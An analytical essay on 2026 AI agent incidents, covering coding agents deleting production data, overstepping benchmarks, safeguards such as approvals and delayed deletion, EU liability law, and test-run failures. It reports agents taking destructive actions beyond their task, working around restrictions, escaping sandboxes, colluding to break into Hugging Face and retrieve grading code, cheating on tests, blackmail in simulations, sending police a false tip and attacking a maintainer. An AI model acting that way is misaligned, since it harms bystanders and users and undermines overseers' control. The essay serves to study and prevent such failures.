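*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files and found that 39% involved deletion. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety problems among 16,586 issues that users had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Neither paper shows how often agents cause such harm, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Agents have continued to delete files. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

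Laboratory tests can measure how often agents go beyond their task, but the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some passwords. In three products that let the agent proceed freely, it went beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, it did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code.

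*SNARE*, a follow-up by Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), contradicts the impression from that result that OpenHands is the safe choice. It recorded overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, and the combination of OpenHands and the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, 57.2%. The method deliberately steered each agent towards the scenarios where it had overstepped most, so 19.5% is not an estimate of everyday behaviour. Both studies suggest that the program around the model matters at least as much as the model.

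Vague instructions produce worse results. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, the target and the stakes. With confirmations switched off, agents affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system, so an agent may not be more careful with production data.

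Wang and colleagues' 108 replications of 96 incidents are closer to real accidents. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. These rates are also higher than in ordinary use, because these runs all included a known hazard. When the researchers removed the hazard blamed in the original report, the models repeated the mistake in at most 1% of runs. Of the 72 incidents in the study that did real harm, 62 involved no attacker, so software that looks for malicious instructions would have found nothing to block in those 62.

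### Safeguards and what they cost

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) credits Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work with the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. For PocketOS, that would have meant a token that could only change domains. Replit adopted the principle after its accident. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so a mistaken command can't delete the original.

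Least privilege takes time, because somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they allow too little. People also work around it. In a Replit forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who called the separation "a little annoying" was advised to connect the live app to the test database, which would recreate the arrangement SaaStr had.

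In Wang and colleagues' tests, requiring user confirmation for destructive steps eliminated the harm for all five models. But confirmation prevents harm only if the user reads the request and rejects it, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but approving so many could easily become a habit.

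Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 2,000 would destroy something important. A developer who reviews every request will approve about 2,000 over 20 working days before reaching the dangerous one. If the agent needs approval only for the 2% of requests that delete or overwrite data, the developer reviews 40 in the same period and is much more likely to notice the dangerous one.

Some developers switch approvals off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who did this because the requests interrupted their work, even though their machines held credentials for production databases. Two of their agents then deleted tables from live systems. The tables were temporary, and the developers meant to rebuild them, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting important ones.

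A coding tool that asks for approval only before dangerous steps must also be able to recognise them. The PocketOS command was a web request, which a coding tool might not identify as a deletion, and Wang and colleagues found that checks on a command's wording missed some rephrased attacks. Railway was better placed to ask, since it knew what it was about to delete. Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. The second option is better, because an agent could type the name itself.

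Warnings take less effort than approvals. When Wang and colleagues added a note naming the hazard and its consequence after each tool's output, the rate of harm fell for every model, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%. But somebody has to know about the hazard beforehand to write the warning. Crane didn't know what the token could do, but Railway did, and could have put a warning in its responses.

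Telling the agent what it may touch has a less certain effect. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and colleagues found that explicitly stating the scope cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping from 15.8% to 3.9% in a small set of tasks. For another model, the benefit shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when they used a wider variety of tasks.

Some mistakes will get through, but users can undo them if actions are reversible. Version histories and snapshots let a user return to an earlier state, but they take up storage, and restoring a snapshot loses any good work done since it was taken. They also need to cover overwriting, which was more common than deletion in the 207 file reports.

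Delaying deletions is a simple way to make them reversible, and Railway extended this protection to requests from programs within days of the accident. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway now delays these deletions by 48 hours. The delay would have spared PocketOS nearly all its trouble, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. It helps less if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and the user doesn't look until Monday morning, 64 hours later, unless they see the restoration link that Railway emails. It would not have helped SaaStr, because Replit's agent emptied a database without deleting the storage underneath.

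The delay can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer called meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed, assumed the command had failed and kept repeating it. Companies also pay to store the data for two more days, and sometimes they have good reason to want it gone at once. These drawbacks seem small compared with losing a production database.

### A taxonomy tested on PocketOS

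*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* sorts the causes of damage by three roles: the model that generates commands, the harness (the surrounding program) that executes them, and the user who reviews requests for approval. In the PocketOS case, the model produced a destructive command that nobody had asked for. Cursor, the harness, ran the command even though, according to Crane, its documentation advertised guardrails against destroying production systems. The user's part is less clear. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to require approval before running commands, so he may have had no request to review.

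The taxonomy has no obvious place for Railway, which issued the token with unrestricted permissions, deleted the volume immediately and stored the backups on that same volume. The omission is understandable because the taxonomy was designed for files on a user's own computer, but Railway made the most useful repairs. An investigator who used only these three roles might recommend a better model, a stricter harness and a more attentive user, but those changes would leave other customers' tokens able to delete everything.

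*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a database of 487 records, treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority. This broader view fits PocketOS better and resembles STPA's approach to the forklift. The registry also separates harm that happened from harm that researchers only showed to be possible, a distinction that many lists of AI incidents blur.

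### What the EU's new liability law covers

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. PocketOS is American, but a similar European company might look to the EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, though the victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. It explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

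The directive also counts the destruction or corruption of data as damage, alongside death, injury and damage to property. A loss like PocketOS's would still not qualify, because only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Even for an individual, under the preamble, lost data does not necessarily amount to a financial loss if the victim can recover it free of charge, for instance from a backup.

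The rental firms' claims would fail for the same reasons. A traveller whose booking disappeared is a natural person, but the missing records were business data, and the directive doesn't cover a purely economic loss such as the cost of a ruined trip. They would all have to rely on their contracts or other national law.

The directive could help someone whose private files an agent erased. Crane mentions a Cursor user who reportedly lost a dissertation and personal data after asking the agent to find duplicate articles. A European in that position might be able to claim for lost family photographs, but not for files used both privately and for work, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. It excludes physical property only if the property is used exclusively for work. If a defective heater set fire to a laptop that a freelance photographer used for both, the photographer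 could claim for the laptop but not for the client pictures stored on it.

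## AI agents that harmed people and organisations outside their task

PocketOS lost its data to an agent it had chosen to use, but agents have also acted against people and organisations that had never asked them for anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers several cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites.

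Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". One of the agencies, the Philadelphia Police Department, made its own statement.

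### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The agent filled in the page's tip form and submitted it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message. The agent wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the website gave no description of the killer. The message ended by asking the police to get in touch if the information was relevant.

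The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it went no further, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". They also said that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The delay was 81 days, though the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives it as two months. Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

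Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands had the same weakness, because a list of banned actions protects only against the actions its author thought of. A clearer instruction might not have been enough. In another case described by Fortune, Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before that step.

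Anthropic says most of the behaviour in its report was "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task, instead of stopping. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. But persistence doesn't seem to explain the Philadelphia tip, because nothing was blocking the agent. It had set itself a task that required a false statement, and then completed it. Training a model to stop at obstacles would probably not prevent another false tip. Giving the agent a copy of the page, with a form that didn't send anything, would have prevented this one.

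### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a much larger incident the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Android Authority reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and that OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack.

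METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. This fits OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), in which five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. If METR is right, agents would still have a reason to break the rules on a test with no answer keys, since every test is scored in some way.

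A company that discovers an intruder has to work out what the intruder reached and close the way in, whatever the intruder's motive. Hugging Face also faced hundreds of agents that could build on one another's progress.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). One reasonable argument for this is that a company that tests how well its agents can hack should expect them to try. It is less obvious that OpenAI should have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate against an outside company. Anthropic's models had got into outside systems earlier in the year, but Anthropic found those cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand.

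OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In doing so it acknowledges that the incident was serious, but the description understates what happened, because a warning shot normally misses and this break-in succeeded.

### Simulations that were not simulations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident from January that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

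One outside partner had built all four evaluations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Android Authority reports that in one case, a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before somebody removed it.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", because the model believed what the instructions said. This explanation is only partly convincing, because when Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked them.

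In the models' favour, Anthropic found that they kept to the exercise, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. It considers the harmful behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for hacking but less reassuring about other harms, since the Philadelphia tip came from a test of ordinary web browsing.

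The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

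| Tests | Runs | Runs that affected outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first review, several models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

AISI's rate is based on only 43 runs and could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but even 11% is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's rate. Much of the gap probably arises because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained access, including runs in which Claude may never have reached the internet. The rates depend on the set-up as well as the model, and both sets of tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. These are two reasons not to apply the rates to customers' use.

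### Victims who never used the agent

Crane could complain to the companies that supplied PocketOS's coding tool and hosting, and decide not to use them again. The people who ran the police website were bystanders who had no such relationship, got no warning and couldn't stop the agent. They could only defend their site against visitors in general, but a tip line has to accept messages from strangers.

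People harmed by an AI agent sometimes can't find out who is responsible. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that he did not know who was running the agent. The post was public, so there is little doubt about what the agent published, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the person running it had encouraged the attack. The answer affects who is to blame, but it would have made little difference to Shambaugh's reputation.

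Agents built the same way can also repeat the same mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web. An agent with the same weakness that visits random websites can instead affect many victims once each.

Suppose a test covers 100,000 random pages, one page in 500 has a form that a person reads, and the agent sends something false through a quarter of those forms:

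100,000 ÷ 500 × ¼ = 50 false messages

Suppose an agent sent one odd, unsolicited message to each of 50 organisations. Most would probably treat it as spam, and none could detect the pattern from a single message. Only the developer, which holds all the transcripts, could notice that its agent had written to all 50.

### How often agents break rules

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 test scenarios. The results varied enormously:

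| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Google models' scores differ almost eightfold, so a customer should check the exact model's score rather than rely on the developer's name. Cheating on a task also does not necessarily harm outsiders, since an agent that fakes a test result may hurt only the person who asked for the work.

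To turn these scores into a rate for real use, one would have to know how often ordinary work resembles the scenarios. Suppose one task in 100 does, and that a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day. The number of tasks with cheating would be:

At 0.8%: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.008 = 80 a day

At 62.8%: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.628 = 6,280 a day

The choice of model clearly matters, but so does the figure of one in 100, which is a guess. If the true figure were one in 10,000, the better model would cheat less than once a day.

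Records of actual use can give a better answer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The model behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in staged coding tests where testers wrote the beginning of its response. In actual use, Anthropic's monitoring found it getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The two figures measure different behaviour, and monitoring can miss cases, so the true difference could be smaller. But we should expect some difference, because every run of a staged test includes the hazard, as in the replicated coding accidents.

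Staged tests can also make a model look safer than it is. In a simulated company in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, while models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward have had perfect scores on the test. However, when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of an expanded version. It explained that the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Haiku 4.5 also invented a witness in Philadelphia, which its blackmail scores could not have predicted even if they were accurate.

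It isn't always obvious what counts as a failure by an AI agent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive had told it to stop. Some people would call that disobedience and others whistleblowing. The Bureau seems right to question how much such constructed scenarios can prove, but the lead researcher's reply that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability also seems fair.

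### What incident databases count

Databases of AI incidents collect cases from outside the laboratory, so they are useful for discovering kinds of harm that testers had not imagined, but much less useful for measuring how common those harms are.

It is hard to decide what to count. A database could record Anthropic's July disclosure as one announcement, three incidents or six runs. The Hugging Face break-in was one attack by about 700 agents. Counting attacks would give it the same weight as the single form sent to the Philadelphia police, while counting agents would give it about 700 times as much.

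The AI Incident Database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first reported case. This suits people studying causes, who don't need to read 50 descriptions of the same false message, but it hides the scale of the harm. An agent that sent one such message and an agent that sent 50 could each have a single entry.

Databases also mix tests with harm to the public. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which testers had told to escape a restricted environment and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its escape on several public websites, apparently without being asked. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, covers blackmail and cheating in simulations. According to its AI-generated summary, no real-world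 harm occurred. Adding up the entries would therefore combine a laboratory finding with events that had real victims. The Agent Incident Registry avoids this by recording the two separately.

The most serious problem is that companies find more incidents when they look harder. Anthropic's January case became public because the company was assembling transcripts for METR and noticed some that its first search had missed. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have fewer recorded incidents. An increase in entries could come from worse agents, more agents, or better searching, and ranking developers by their number of incidents would count against those that disclose most. A fair rate would need the number of tasks carried out, just as a fair rate for robotaxis needs mileage, and a measure of how thoroughly each developer had searched.

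### Restricting tests, and telling the victims

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Cutting off internet access is the strongest of the responses, because it prevents an agent from sending anything to the police website even if its instructions don't forbid it.

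The drawback is that people will use these agents on the real internet, where pages change and other people respond. Saved copies of websites would keep much of the realism of a browsing test, but they are less useful for testing how an agent reacts when a stranger answers its message. Developers may therefore eventually want some live testing again, which they could limit to sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

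Anthropic has also built an automatic monitor for its tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking beforehand matters because nobody can recall a form once a stranger has received it.

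This monitor would probably have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the agent had internet access as part of the test and was not trying to escape. Simply blocking the agent from submitting forms to outside websites would have been more effective.

Reviewing transcripts afterwards can find cases that a live monitor misses, but no team of people could read 9.2 million of them, so Anthropic used Claude. The reviewer may have the same weaknesses as the agent. A model that sends a false witness statement without objecting may also fail to flag one in a transcript. People could get some idea of how much the model missed by checking a random sample that included transcripts it had passed.

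Anthropic notified every government agency involved in the cases it reported in October, and briefed the White House. It deserves some credit for volunteering these cases, whereas Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports to regulators. But the police waited 81 days to be notified. A deadline for telling victims would help only after the company had found the problem, so the company would also need to search for incidents regularly. In the January hacking case, Anthropic took about seven months to identify the incident.

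Victims also need somewhere to complain. Anthropic accepts reports of safety problems by email, has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities, and lets website owners block their sites from Claude's web search. These channels help people who know that Claude was responsible, but the police had a message that appeared to come from a human witness, and Shambaugh had an agent whose owner he couldn't identify.

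Agents could identify themselves and give a contact address whenever they submit a form or publish something. Criminals would leave this information out, but Anthropic was running an ordinary test and had no reason to hide. If the tip had included this information, the police could have asked the company about it in July.
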